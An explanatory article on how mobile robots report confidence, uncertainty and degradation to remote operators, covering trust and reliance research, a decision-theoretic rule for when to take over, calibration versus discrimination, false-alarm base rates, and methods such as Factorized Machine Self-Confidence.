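# Robot confidence, uncertainty and reliability displays and operator reliance

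## What a robot can tell its operator about its own reliability

Many mobile robots steer themselves for part of a mission, and a remote operator (the person who drives the robot, supervises it or can take over from it) does the rest. Pilots and drivers divide work with autopilots and automated cars in much the same way. All of these systems sometimes fail, so engineers have built interfaces that show the operator how well the machine is likely to perform. Researchers in robotics and in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) study whether operators use this information well.

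Suppose an operator is driving a wheeled robot through a damaged building and sees only what its camera sends back. She can choose between two autonomy modes, which set how much control she and the robot each have. In one, she steers with a joystick. In the other, she marks a point on a map and the robot finds its own way there. She prefers to let the robot drive because she is also searching the camera picture for casualties. When the robot turns into a dusty corridor, its estimated chance of reaching the next point, shown in the corner of her screen, falls from 85% to 40%. She can take the joystick, or she can let the robot carry on and keep searching. Her control allocation is how she divides the driving between the two modes over the whole mission, and displaying the estimate is useful if it improves that allocation.

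*Robot Health Indicator* (Ramesh, Englund and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which eight people drove a simulated Clearpath Husky, a four-wheeled field robot, through arenas with obstacles, uneven ground and patches of laser noise. They could switch freely between joystick and autonomous driving. On a second screen, they also judged whether pairs of 3D shapes matched, which kept them busy. In one of each participant's two runs, the interface showed a "health bar" that changed from green through amber to red as the robot's performance degraded.

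### Four kinds of message

*Stated reliability* is an overall success rate that someone tells the operator, usually before she starts, such as "this robot reaches its target point 80% of the time." The figure is an average over clear and dusty corridors, so it doesn't change from one to the next. It can help her decide whether to use autonomous driving at all, but not in which corridors to take over.

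A *confidence report* is the system's own estimate of how likely it is to succeed at this task or moment, like the 40% in the corner of the screen. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) calls the computation behind this estimate self-assessment and says a robot can do it before, during or after a task. An estimate made before the run would have missed the dust. The paper also allows for reports that give more than a probability, either a set of measurements that correlate with success or an explanation of what is causing the trouble. "40%, because the laser is picking up dust" gives the operator something she can check against the camera picture. How far she should believe the 40% depends on report calibration (whether reports of 40% come true 40% of the time) and discrimination (whether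 the reports separate attempts that will succeed from those that will fail).

An *uncertainty display* shows how uncertain the system's estimates are. For example, the operator's map might show an ellipse covering the area where the robot may be, and the ellipse grows in dust. The operator has to work out the consequences herself. Half a metre of uncertainty about position hardly matters in an open hall, but it may well cause a collision at a narrow doorway.

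A *degradation cue* signals that a sensor, a link or the robot's performance has become worse. A warning light for the laser scanner is the simplest case. Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022), in *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, chose five signs of trouble for a mobile robot:

- it stops getting closer to its goal;
- it jolts, as on broken ground;
- two estimates of its position drift apart, which happens when the wheels spin and the robot stands still;
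- its speed sits near zero or above the normal maximum;
- its laser scan becomes noisy.

Their software merges the five into a single health value, and the health bar in the later experiment displays that value.

In the dusty corridor, three of the four messages would change together. Dust corrupts the laser scan, the position estimate widens, and the chance of reaching the next point falls, while the stated reliability stays at 80%. The categories also overlap. The experimenters told participants that lower health made failure more likely, which brings the health bar close to a confidence report. But health is an index, so a value of 0.6 does not mean that the robot will succeed six times in ten. The researchers set the bar's thresholds from experience, with green above 0.7 and red below 0.5. Some participants had trouble interpreting the bar. Before anyone had explained it, one thought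 the number was a count of seconds. Another found red and green helpful but did not know what to do at amber.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See's (2004) review *Trust in automation*, whose definitions much of the later literature follows, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. An operator relies on a system when she leaves it in control or acts on its advice. Trust comes earlier in a chain that Lee and See borrow from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust the autonomous mode but keep the joystick because the doorway is two metres away and she has no time to switch, or because switching is more trouble than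 it saves. She may also distrust the robot but leave it in control because she has just spotted a casualty and cannot look away.

Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues (2012), in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, found a mismatch between reported trust and reliance in data from a real robot. Participants sent it through a slalom course while the experimenters lowered its reliability at preset places, and a spoken message after each wrong turn gave the running count of errors. Among people who changed autonomy mode after such a warning, those who had received more warnings before switching reported lower trust (a correlation of −0.40) but spent more of the run in full autonomy (+0.42). A questionnaire alone would therefore have given the wrong idea of how these people used the controls. The researchers suspect that people facing repeated failures could not tell the robot's mistakes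 from their own and settled for the easier mode. The reliance may instead have caused the warnings to accumulate, since somebody who stays in the autonomous mode while the robot is unreliable sits through more errors. The evidence is also limited, because only 39 of the 400 mode switches followed a warning.

*The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Lewis, Sycara and Walker, describes a starker case, a fire-evacuation experiment in which a real robot led each participant through a campus building by a needlessly roundabout route before an emergency began. Even the people who rated the robot a poor guide followed it. In an earlier simulation by the experimenters, people who distrusted the robot were less likely to follow it. The participants were evacuees and did not operate the robot, but the difference between the two results is a reason to be careful when a simulator study reports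 that trust and behaviour were correlated.

### Overuse, underuse and calibration

Operators can rely on automation too much or too little, and the usual terms for these errors, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). In misuse, the operator leaves the automation in charge, or stops monitoring it, when she should not. In disuse, she neglects automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

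Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse and trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the fault is. Suppose, for illustration, that a degradation cue comes on in 95% of the minutes when the robot is in trouble and in 5% of the others. If the robot is in trouble for 10 minutes in every 1,000, the cue will come on in 9 or 10 of those and in about 50 healthy ones, so roughly one warning in six is real. An operator who learns to ignore such a cue is responding sensibly to what she has seen, but she will also ignore it in the dusty corridor.

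Operators need appropriate reliance, which means relying on the system where it does better than they would and not where it does worse. Lee and See argue that this depends partly on trust calibration, the match between the operator's trust and what the system can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also describe trust's resolution, which is how finely it separates different levels of capability, and its specificity, which is whether it attaches to a particular function or moment or only to the system as a whole.

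For a robot in a building, whether an operator's trust follows changes in reliability over time (its temporal specificity) may matter more than whether it matches the average. Suppose the robot gets through 90% of clear corridors and 30% of dusty ones, and the two are equally common, so it succeeds 60% of the time overall. An operator who expects 60% everywhere has the average right but doesn't know when to take the joystick. Telling her the correct average wouldn't help her decide. Confidence reports, uncertainty displays and degradation cues can in principle help, because they change with the corridor.

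### Acting on an alarm, and staying passive without one

A warning system also gives the operator information when it is silent. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is staying passive as long as it does not. This sense of reliance is narrower than Lee and See's. The operator complies when she takes the joystick after the bar turns red, and she relies in Meyer's sense when she keeps searching for casualties while the bar is green.

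*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether false alarms damage only compliance with an alarm and missed faults damage only reliance on its silence. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had no help. The other three had a voice alarm that was perfect for one group, prone to false alarms for another and prone to misses for the third. Over 80 trials, the false-alarm-prone version caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without one. The miss-prone version never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both were therefore right on 48 of the 80 trials, and a designer could accurately have described either as "correct 60% of the time".

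People with the miss-prone alarm answered every alarm, but they had to keep checking the gauge in between, and their tracking suffered. Those with the false-alarm-prone alarm went along with only 35% of the false alarms. They also tracked worse than the perfect-alarm group on trials where the alarm stayed silent and nothing was wrong. They seem to have kept checking the gauge during these silences, even though their alarm never missed a failure. They were also worse than people with no alarm at telling failures from normal readings. The groups were small, about eight people each, and few real warning systems give false alarms on four trials in five. Still, the result suggests that a confidence display that drops too readily may distract operators from their other work even while it is green.

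### What experiments measure

Experimenters mostly draw on the same handful of measures:

- trust ratings, from a questionnaire after the run or repeated during it;
- the share of time the operator spends in the autonomous mode;
- the number of mode switches, and what preceded them;
- takeover time, from a warning or a failure to the moment the operator takes control;
- task errors, such as collisions, wrong turns or missed targets, often with a score on a second task to show the workload.

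Ratings are the most direct measure of an attitude, but they are also the most awkward to collect. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) argue that a rating taken after the run masks changes in trust during it. This is a reason to measure trust in real time, by having operators report it repeatedly during the task. Questionnaires also vary in quality. Lewis and colleagues describe a carefully developed 12-item scale whose scores did not change when experimenters changed a system's reliability, although other questionnaires detected the change.

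Higher trust is a benefit only if the operator trusted the system too little before, though many studies report it as if it were always one. An effective display should lower trust in a failing robot. The Carnegie Mellon group behind the slalom study reports, in a project report on Grantome, a website that lists research grants, that operators trusted the robot system more when they were less aware of the situation around it. Lewis and colleagues cite a simulated robot whose explanations of its decisions raised trust in its more reliable version but did not change performance.

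Measures of behaviour, such as how much the operator uses the autonomous mode or how often she switches modes, can mislead too. Suppose the operator in the building gets through 70% of corridors of either kind by joystick, while the robot gets through 90% in clear air and 30% in dust. If she drives in the dust and leaves the clear corridors to the robot, 80% of the attempts succeed, but if she does the reverse, 50% do. In both cases she has used the autonomous mode for half the corridors and may have switched equally often.

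The health-bar experiment by Ramesh and colleagues is more useful than most because it recorded who was driving while the robot was unhealthy. Participants drove manually for 64.6% of that time with the bar and 45.2% without it. The reported averages imply that they drove manually for roughly 24% of the healthy periods with the bar and 21% without. The extra manual driving therefore fell mostly where the bar was amber or red, as a designer would hope. But accuracy on the shape task dropped from 94.6% to 90.1% with the bar, and the runs took just as long. The experiment had only eight participants, so none of these findings is firm.

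The study has another limit that more participants would not remove, because the same health value coloured the bar and defined which periods counted as unhealthy. The result shows that people followed the bar, but it does not show whether the robot would have failed in those places if they had left it alone. To test whether a message shifts control between robot and operator at the right moments, an experiment has to record who was driving when the message changed and how well the robot and the operator would each have done from there.

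## When a confidence report should change who is in control

To judge whether an operator used a confidence report well, researchers need a standard for what she should have done. The usual standard, from decision theory, is that she should take over when she expects a better result from driving than from leaving the robot in control, after subtracting what she loses by taking over.

### The takeover rule

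Divide the route into segments, each of which the robot or the operator either completes or fails. For a segment on which the robot shows report *r*:

- *A(r)* is the chance that the robot completes the segment by itself;
- *M(r)* is the chance that the operator completes it manually;
- *V* is how much better a success is than a failure;
- *e* is the effort of driving, including whatever she neglects meanwhile, such as the search for casualties;
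- *s* is the cost of switching modes, in time and attention.

She should take over when

*M(r)* × *V* − *e* − *s* > *A(r)* × *V*

Dividing by *V* shortens this to *M(r)* − *A(r)* > *k*, where *k* = (*e* + *s*)/*V* is the burden of a takeover relative to the value of one success. If *k* is 0.1, taking over is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than ten percentage points.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used expected values in a similar way to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved the short version of the rule for two classifiers, where a model that needs little compute can pass a case to one that needs more. They also showed that the loss from a wrong decision equals the margin by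 which it breaks the rule. An operator therefore loses little by erring when the options are nearly tied, and an experimenter who only counts her wrong decisions will misjudge her performance.

Once the operator is driving, returning control to the robot requires a second switch. She should keep the joystick until the robot's advantage, plus the effort she would save, outweighs the burden of that switch. This stops her from changing modes every time the confidence report briefly changes.

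Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, worked out the best switching policy for a whole run instead of one segment. They simulated a drone descending to a set altitude, with a fast controller that incurred higher penalties standing in for the human and a slower one that incurred lower penalties as the autopilot. The total penalty, which combined control performance and switching, was 45.6 for the autopilot alone, 43.2 for the simulated human alone and 40.5 for the optimal policy. A simpler policy, which gave the simulated human control whenever the drone was far from its target, had a penalty of 55.3. Banik and Hovakimyan blame unnecessary switches, but the simpler policy averaged 0.92 switches a run and the optimal one 1.8, so bad timing seems the likelier cause. No real person took part, but the result illustrates that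 an operator should not always take over from a robot in visible trouble.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot completes 80% of segments and the operator completes 75%, whichever segments she drives. Without a confidence report, she should leave the robot in control throughout. Now suppose the robot reports "high" confidence on 75% of segments, of which it completes 95%, and "low" confidence on the other 25%, of which it completes 35%. Taking over lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points on a "high" segment and raises it by 40 on a "low" one, so she should take over on "low" segments if *k* is below 0.4.

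| What the operator does | Segments completed |
|---|---|
| Leaves the robot in control throughout | 80% |
| Drives throughout | 75% |
| Takes over on "low" | 90% |
| Takes over on "high" | 65% |
| Takes over on "low" when the report is random | 78.75% |

The 90% is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.75. A random report shows "low" equally often, but the robot completes 80% of segments under either label, so the sum becomes 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75, or 78.75%. The operator takes over in 25 of every 100 segments with either report. Compared with leaving the robot in control throughout, those takeovers gain ten successes with the real report and lose 1.25 with the random one. If each takeover counts as a loss of 0.1 of a success, the totals fall to 87.5 with the real report and 76.25 with the random one. Operators in some simulator experiments have followed random reports.

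*Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) contains a similar comparison for a classifier that hands over 34.5% of its cases. Handing over random cases left the error rate at 16.8%, while handing over the least reliable ones cut it to 6.9%. Random choice did no harm there because the error rate covers only the cases the classifier kept. In the robot example, the operator's failures count too, and she drives worse than the robot on average.

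### Calibration without discrimination

A robot that reports "80%" on every segment is perfectly calibrated in this example, because it does complete 80% of them. But the operator can't tell from an overall average when to take over. She would leave the robot in control on every segment if her own completion rate were 75%, and would drive every segment herself if it were 85% and driving had no downside for her.

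Weather forecasters have the same problem. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One correctly forecasts 100% and 0% in turn, and the other forecasts 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), distinguishes them. It is the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term, and lower is better for both. The refinement term measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases with the same forecast. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) credits the idea of refinement to DeGroot and Fienberg.

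For the constant "80%", the calibration term is zero and refinement is 0.16. If the robot shows "95%" and "35%" in place of "high" and "low", calibration is again zero and refinement falls to 0.0925. If it instead shows "99%" and "70%" on the same segments, the calibration term rises to about 0.032, for a total of 0.124, which is still better than the perfectly calibrated constant's 0.16.

An operator who takes that "70%" literally will think she is only five points better than the robot. If *k* is 0.1, she will leave the robot in control and lose 0.3 of a success each time. Once she has learned that the robot usually fails at "70%", she can take over there and complete 90% of segments. An engineer could also fix the display by relabelling it. Relabelling would not help if the display always showed "80%", because good and bad segments would still have the same label.

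*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) tests this point on models that label images pixel by pixel. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that stretches or shrinks all of a model's confidence scores, left the ranking of pixels by uncertainty unchanged. A system that refers the most uncertain pixels for review would therefore refer the same ones before and after the correction. But an operator has to compare the robot's confidence figure with her own chance of success, so the numbers matter to her as well as their order.

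Discrimination also has to be large enough to change a decision. If the robot completed 84% of "high" segments and 76% of "low" ones, the report would be somewhat informative, but an operator who completes 75% should still never take over. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) describes a related weakness in question-answering models, whose usual confidence score tends to bunch near the middle of its range. This barely affected measured calibration, but it made the score less informative about many of the questions. However, more informative predictions are harder to keep calibrated, as *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points out.

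### Rare failures and false warnings

The "low" report can also serve as a warning of failure. In the example the robot fails on 20 of every 100 segments. "Low" appears on 81% of those failures and on 11% of the successes, and 65% of the warnings come true. That last figure depends on how often the robot fails. By Bayes' rule,

*P(F|W)* = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Here *P(F|W)* is the chance that the robot will fail if left in control after a warning. The base rate *b* is the share of all segments on which it fails, *h* is the share of failures that come with a warning, and *f* is the share of successes that come with one.

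Suppose engineers improve the robot until it fails on only 1% of segments, while *h* and *f* stay the same. Real warnings then occur on 0.81 × 0.01, or about 0.8%, of segments and false ones on 0.11 × 0.99, or about 11%, so only 7% of warnings are now real. For comparison, the table includes a better detector with the same rates as the degradation cue described earlier, whose warnings were real about one time in six.

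| Robot fails on | "Low" report (*h* = 81%, *f* = 11%): warnings that are real | Better detector (*h* = 95%, *f* = 5%): warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of segments | 65% | 83% |
| 5% | 28% | 50% |
| 1% | 7% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 2% |

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes the same problem in cars, where collisions are rare enough to make most alarms false.

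Under the takeover rule, an operator who completes 75% of segments should take over only when *P(F|W)* exceeds 25% plus *k*. With the better detector, a robot that fails on 1% of segments still completes 84% of the segments that carry a warning. The operator would do worse by taking over, so she is right to ignore the warning.

This assumes that a failure is equally bad whoever is driving. If the robot's failures instead end in a stairwell and are ten times as bad as hers, leaving it in control under a warning does as much expected harm as 1.6 ordinary failures, against 0.25 if she drives. Unless taking over has very large drawbacks, she should do so at every warning, even though five out of six are false. She can also check the camera first. If a glance always shows whether the warning is real, she will take over on 16 warnings in 100 and complete 12 of those segments. Ignoring the drawbacks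 of switching, the glance is worth making if its own drawbacks amount to less than 0.12 of a success.

Designers have to weigh the same quantities when they set a warning's threshold. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, take the best setting from signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of separating signals from noise. The detector should warn when the sensor reading is more typical of failure than of success by a factor of at least

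((1 − *b*)/*b*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If a missed failure and a false alarm are equally harmful and the base rate of failure is 1%, a confidence reading should change who is in control only if it is at least 99 times as likely before a failure as when no failure follows. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, a factor of about 5 is enough, and the designer should accept the extra false alarms.

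Some warnings that look false are still informative. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee distinguish false alarms, which occur at random and which the driver cannot interpret, from unnecessary alarms, which occur in situations that the algorithm classifies as hazardous but the driver does not. In the worked example, the robot completes 35% of "low" segments, so one success in thick dust is no evidence against the report.

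Engineers often know *h* and *f*, but the operator needs *P(F|W)*. Du, Huang and Yang (2019, *Not all information is equal*) tested which figures to give people. Their 60 participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred and could switch to a second display to look for threats in photographs, helped by an imperfect detector. One group learned how often the detector was right when it raised an alarm and when it stayed silent. When it stayed silent, they could trust it without checking, and they did so 84% of the time with a less reliable detector and 91% with a better one. The group that learned the detector's hit and correct-rejection rates did so only 38% and 60% of the time. That group also had a lower combined score on the two tasks than either the first group or a third group, which learned only the overall success rate.

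Du and colleagues treat the shares of silences that were right, 92% and 97%, as the ideal rates of leaving silences unchecked. But if all silences look alike to the operator, maximizing expected value means checking all of them or none.

### Where the rule is hard to apply

A takeover takes time and may come too late. In Banik and Hovakimyan's model, an operator's attempt to take over succeeds only with some probability, and the switching penalty *k* applies either way. If half of her attempts come too late and *k* is 0.1, trying to take over is worthwhile only when driving has an advantage of more than 20 points. An earlier warning would help, but Jones explains in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that earlier warnings to drivers are also more often unnecessary. Haste can also lower *M(r)*. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), an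 account of 16 search-and-rescue missions, quotes an operator who found the robot too slow, took the controls and drove it at full speed into the side of a branch.

An operator who has been watching or doing something else may also drive worse than one who has been at the controls. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a process may add to the problems of the person left responsible for abnormal conditions. If the operator in the example completes only 50% of the segments she takes over, her advantage on "low" segments shrinks from 40 points to 15. She might then benefit from driving some "high" segments to stay in practice. The rule leaves out that benefit because it is applied to each segment separately.

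The example is also based on the assumption that she completes 75% of segments whether the report is "high" or "low". Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the first system's confidence is enough to decide when to hand over if the fallback is equally good on every case, but that it can mislead if the fallback is weak on the same hard cases. Dust that interferes with the laser may also obscure the operator's camera view of the corridor. Suppose she completes 90% of "high" segments and 30% of "low" ones, which still averages 75%. She is now five points worse than the robot on both kinds of segment. If she takes over on "low", the completion rate is 78.75%, the same as if she followed a random report, even though the report is as accurate as before.

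The operator also has to know how well she drives. Marusich, Files and colleagues propose in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts* that people ask how far to rely on a system in a given situation relative to their other sources of information, including their own judgement. If the robot's report discriminates well, her estimate of her own success rate can be far off without changing her decisions. Costs aside, any estimate between 35% and 95% will lead her to the right choice on every segment of the original example. If she believes her rate is 97%, she will always drive and complete 75% of segments. If she believes it is 30%, she will never drive and the robot will complete 80%. When the robot's two success rates are 84% and 70%, her estimate has to fall within that much narrower range.

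People do not always switch control at the right time. Meyer and Kuchar's review of experiments found that people gave too little weight to valid warnings and too much to worthless ones. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), drivers of a remote robot did better on the main task when software could also switch modes than when only they could. Some of the drivers' own switches seemed redundant. The average time spent in autonomy did not differ significantly between the conditions, which suggests that the software helped by switching at better times.

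## How robots calculate the confidence they report

The takeover rule requires an estimate of the robot's chance of completing the next segment. The robot can calculate this by simulating the segment repeatedly and measuring how often it succeeds. Other methods check whether the assumptions behind the robot's software still hold, or monitor its sensors and movements for signs of trouble.

### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

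Hutchins and colleagues introduced the term "machine self-confidence" for a robot's rating of its own abilities, but experts had to set the ratings by hand for each system. A group at the University of Colorado Boulder then developed Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a framework in which the robot calculates the ratings itself. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, divide the robot's confidence into five factors:

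- outcome assessment: how likely the robot's plan is to give acceptable results, and by what margin;
- solver quality: how good the plan is compared with one from a more powerful planner;
- model quality: how well the robot's predictions match what it observes;
- alignment with user intent: whether the robot has turned the operator's instructions into the right goal;
- past experience: how this robot and others have done on similar tasks.

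A low outcome score can have different causes, which is one reason to keep the factors separate. Israelsen and colleagues simulated a delivery truck that had to reach its destination before a motorcycle gang caught it. On one road map, the gang caught the truck in slightly more than half of 10,000 runs, even though the truck had the best possible plan. The outcome score was low because the map was hard. On an easier map, the score fell to its minimum because the planning software had not finished its calculation. An operator who saw only the outcome score could not tell that more planning time would help on the easier map but not on the hard one.

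Solver quality would help her tell them apart. The robot compares the results of its own planner with those of a "trusted" planner that uses more computing power. It would be impractical to run the trusted planner before every task, so Israelsen and colleagues ran it in advance on 341 random road maps and trained neural networks to predict its results on others. The score runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means that the two planners do equally well. (The printed formula has its sign reversed, so a worse planner would score above 1, but the reported results follow the intended scale.)

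Planners that looked six to ten moves ahead did about equally well on a map with 13 junctions. On a map with 45 junctions, planners that looked seven or ten moves ahead did far worse than one that looked 25 ahead. A planner that looked only one move ahead still scored 0.83 on the larger map, possibly because planners that looked slightly further ahead hesitated and lost time.

The group has also developed a calculation for model quality, which is the basis of the reassessment method described below. The other two factors are harder to calculate. To rate alignment with user intent, the robot would need to determine whether its task description includes everything the operator cares about, and Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique for doing this. They also have not settled how to combine the factors into a single score. The simplest options are to show all five or only the worst.

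### From simulated runs to a label

Outcome assessment starts from the robot's model of itself and its surroundings. The robot simulates the task many times, with chance events such as wheel slip varying from run to run, and records a result for each run, such as the time taken. Someone also has to choose the worst acceptable result, for example a time limit. The software then calculates two averages over all the runs:

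- *U* is the average amount by which runs beat the limit, with late runs counted as zero;
- *L* is the average amount by which runs miss the limit, with runs that meet it counted as zero.

In its simplest form, the score is

(*U* − *L*) / (*U* + *L*)

The score is −1 if every run misses the limit and 1 if every run beats it. Suppose the robot in the damaged building has 60 seconds to reach its next point. In ten simulated runs, it arrives after 50 seconds seven times and after 90 seconds three times. Then *U* is 0.7 × 10 = 7, *L* is 0.3 × 30 = 9, and the score is −2/16, or about −0.13.

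The last step is to turn the score into a label. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), which tested such reports with 155 people online, called scores from −0.25 to 0.25 "fair". Higher scores were "good" up to 0.75 and "very good" beyond that, while lower scores were "bad" down to −0.75 and "very bad" beyond that. The robot in the example would therefore report "fair" confidence. The table applies the same labels to other sets of ten runs.

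| Ten simulated runs, limit 60 seconds | On time | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven take 50 s, three take 90 s | 70% | −0.13 | fair |
| Seven take 50 s, three take 62 s | 70% | 0.84 | very good |
| Nine take 50 s, one takes 90 s | 90% | 0.50 | good |
| Five take 30 s, five take 70 s | 50% | 0.50 | good |

The first two robots are equally likely to be on time but get different labels. The last two get the same label, although one is on time far more often. This happens because the score depends on how early or late the runs are as well as how many are late. The score is zero when the average result equals the limit, and the average run in the first row takes 62 seconds. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that a moderately positive score can mean either likely small gains with a remote chance of a large loss, or an unlikely large gain with small losses the rest of the time.

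This way of weighing results comes from finance, where analysts use it to compare investments. One argument for it is that people tend to judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. It also makes sense if being a little late matters less than being very late. But an operator needs the robot's chance of success to apply the takeover rule, and she cannot work that out from "fair" or even from −0.13.

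A variant described by Israelsen and colleagues avoids this by ignoring the margins and using only the chances of meeting and missing the limit. If the robot meets the limit with probability *p*, the same formula gives 2*p* − 1. A score of 0.4 therefore means a 70% chance, and the interface could equally well show that percentage.

With the weighted version, the designer also has to decide what time to assign to a run that never finishes. If the three late runs in the first row had got stuck instead, assigning each 120 seconds would give a score of −0.44 and the label "bad". Assigning each 600 seconds would give −0.92 and "very bad", even though the robot's chance of arriving on time would still be 70%.

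The 2022 experiment had a similar feature. The robot gained 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling into a crater and lost one for each move. The lowest acceptable total was zero. Suppose a robot either reaches the goal in 30 moves, for 70 points, or falls into a crater after 15, for −115. It would have to reach the goal in 62% of its simulations to get a confidence score of zero, the middle of the "fair" band. Yet the experiment defined "fair" as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of the user's expectations.

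The formula printed in the 2022 paper cannot give a score below zero, so the robot could never have reported "bad" or "very bad" confidence. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) prints a version on a scale from 0 to 1 with a similar problem. Its score cannot fall below 0.5, which again means "fair". Both papers put the ratio of *U* to *L* directly into an S-shaped function. The function needs positive and negative inputs to cover its full range, but the ratio as printed never changes sign. Israelsen and colleagues take the logarithm of the ratio first, which solves the problem and leads to the formula used above. The 2024 robot did report "very bad" confidence in a demonstration, so its software presumably used a different formula from the printed one.

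The labels also changed between the two papers. On a common scale, a score of 0.6 is "good" under the 2022 bands and "very good" under the 2024 bands. An operator who learned what "good" means on one system could misread it on the other.

### When observations stop matching predictions

A score calculated before the run goes out of date if conditions change. The robot's simulations are slow, so Conlon and colleagues designed a quick check that runs every second and triggers new simulations only when the robot's observations differ enough from its predictions.

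The predictions come from the initial simulations, which also show where the robot should be at each moment. As the robot drives, the software calculates a surprise index, which is the total probability of all positions that were less likely, according to the model, than the observed one. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will be 4 metres along the corridor, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The index is 1 if the robot is at 4 metres, 0.32 if it is at 5 and about 0.05 if it is at 6. Despite the name, a low index means a big surprise. The software calculates an index for each of the robot's three position coordinates and triggers a reassessment if the lowest is below a set threshold.

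Conlon and colleagues tested the index in simulation and on a real Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot. The table shows the average index over 20 trials of each condition. For the rough ground, they disturbed the robot's motion in one area of the simulator and used sandbags in the laboratory.

| Condition | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground, included in the robot's model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
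| Rough ground, missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Blocked path, missing from the model | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The first two conditions used the same ground and differed only in the robot's information about it. The index therefore measures how accurate the model is, not how hard the task is. A robot that correctly predicts it will struggle over sandbags will show a high index, but its outcome score should have been lower from the start.

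The averages in the first row, about 0.9, are too high for accurate predictions. If the model had predicted the spread of positions correctly, the index for one coordinate would have averaged 0.5, and the lowest of three would usually have been lower still. The high averages mean that the model predicted a much wider spread than the robot's movements had. In a related simulation, Conlon and colleagues set a minimum for the predicted spread so that an overconfident model would not trigger constant reassessments. But when the predicted spread is too wide, the robot can drift further off course before the check triggers a reassessment.

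They also varied the threshold from 0 to 1 on a simulated course with rough ground followed by a wall, neither of which was in the robot's model at the start. The robot never reassessed at 0 and reassessed almost continuously at 1. Over 140 runs, the error in the reported score tended to be smaller at higher thresholds (a correlation of −0.75), but the robot tended to spend a larger share of the task time computing (+0.86).

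The error in this test was the difference between the latest reported score and the score the robot would have reported if it had rerun its simulations at every step. The test therefore measures how quickly a report goes out of date. Conlon and colleagues did not compare the scores with how often the robot succeeded, so the test does not show whether the scores were well calibrated.

Each surprise check took about 0.003 seconds and each reassessment about 46 seconds. The robot's 60-second limit for reaching its goal counted only driving time, but an operator searching for casualties would also lose the time spent on reassessments. Each reassessment used only ten simulated runs. If the robot's true chance of success is 70%, an estimate from ten runs has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. A hundred runs would reduce that to about 5 points but take nearly eight minutes at the same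 speed.

The method was tested with a human supervisor only in a demonstration, where the first author supervised the real robot for ten runs. In each run, someone placed a cardboard box in the robot's path. The robot stopped, its surprise index fell, and after new simulations it reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor drove the robot around the box and returned control to it. After reassessing again, the robot reported "very good confidence" and finished the course.

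This shows that the parts work together on a real machine, but not that the reports improve an operator's decisions. The supervisor had helped design the method, and there was no comparison run without it. He could probably have managed without the report, since the robot had stopped and he had its camera picture.

### Checking assumptions and watching for symptoms

Another approach is to test directly whether the robot's software suits the situation. Cao, Gautam and colleagues, in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, start from the idea that every decision-making program relies on assumptions, such as that the wheels grip the floor or that the map is current. The designer lists these assumptions and writes a checker for each, as well as progress checkers that estimate how much of the task the robot has completed.

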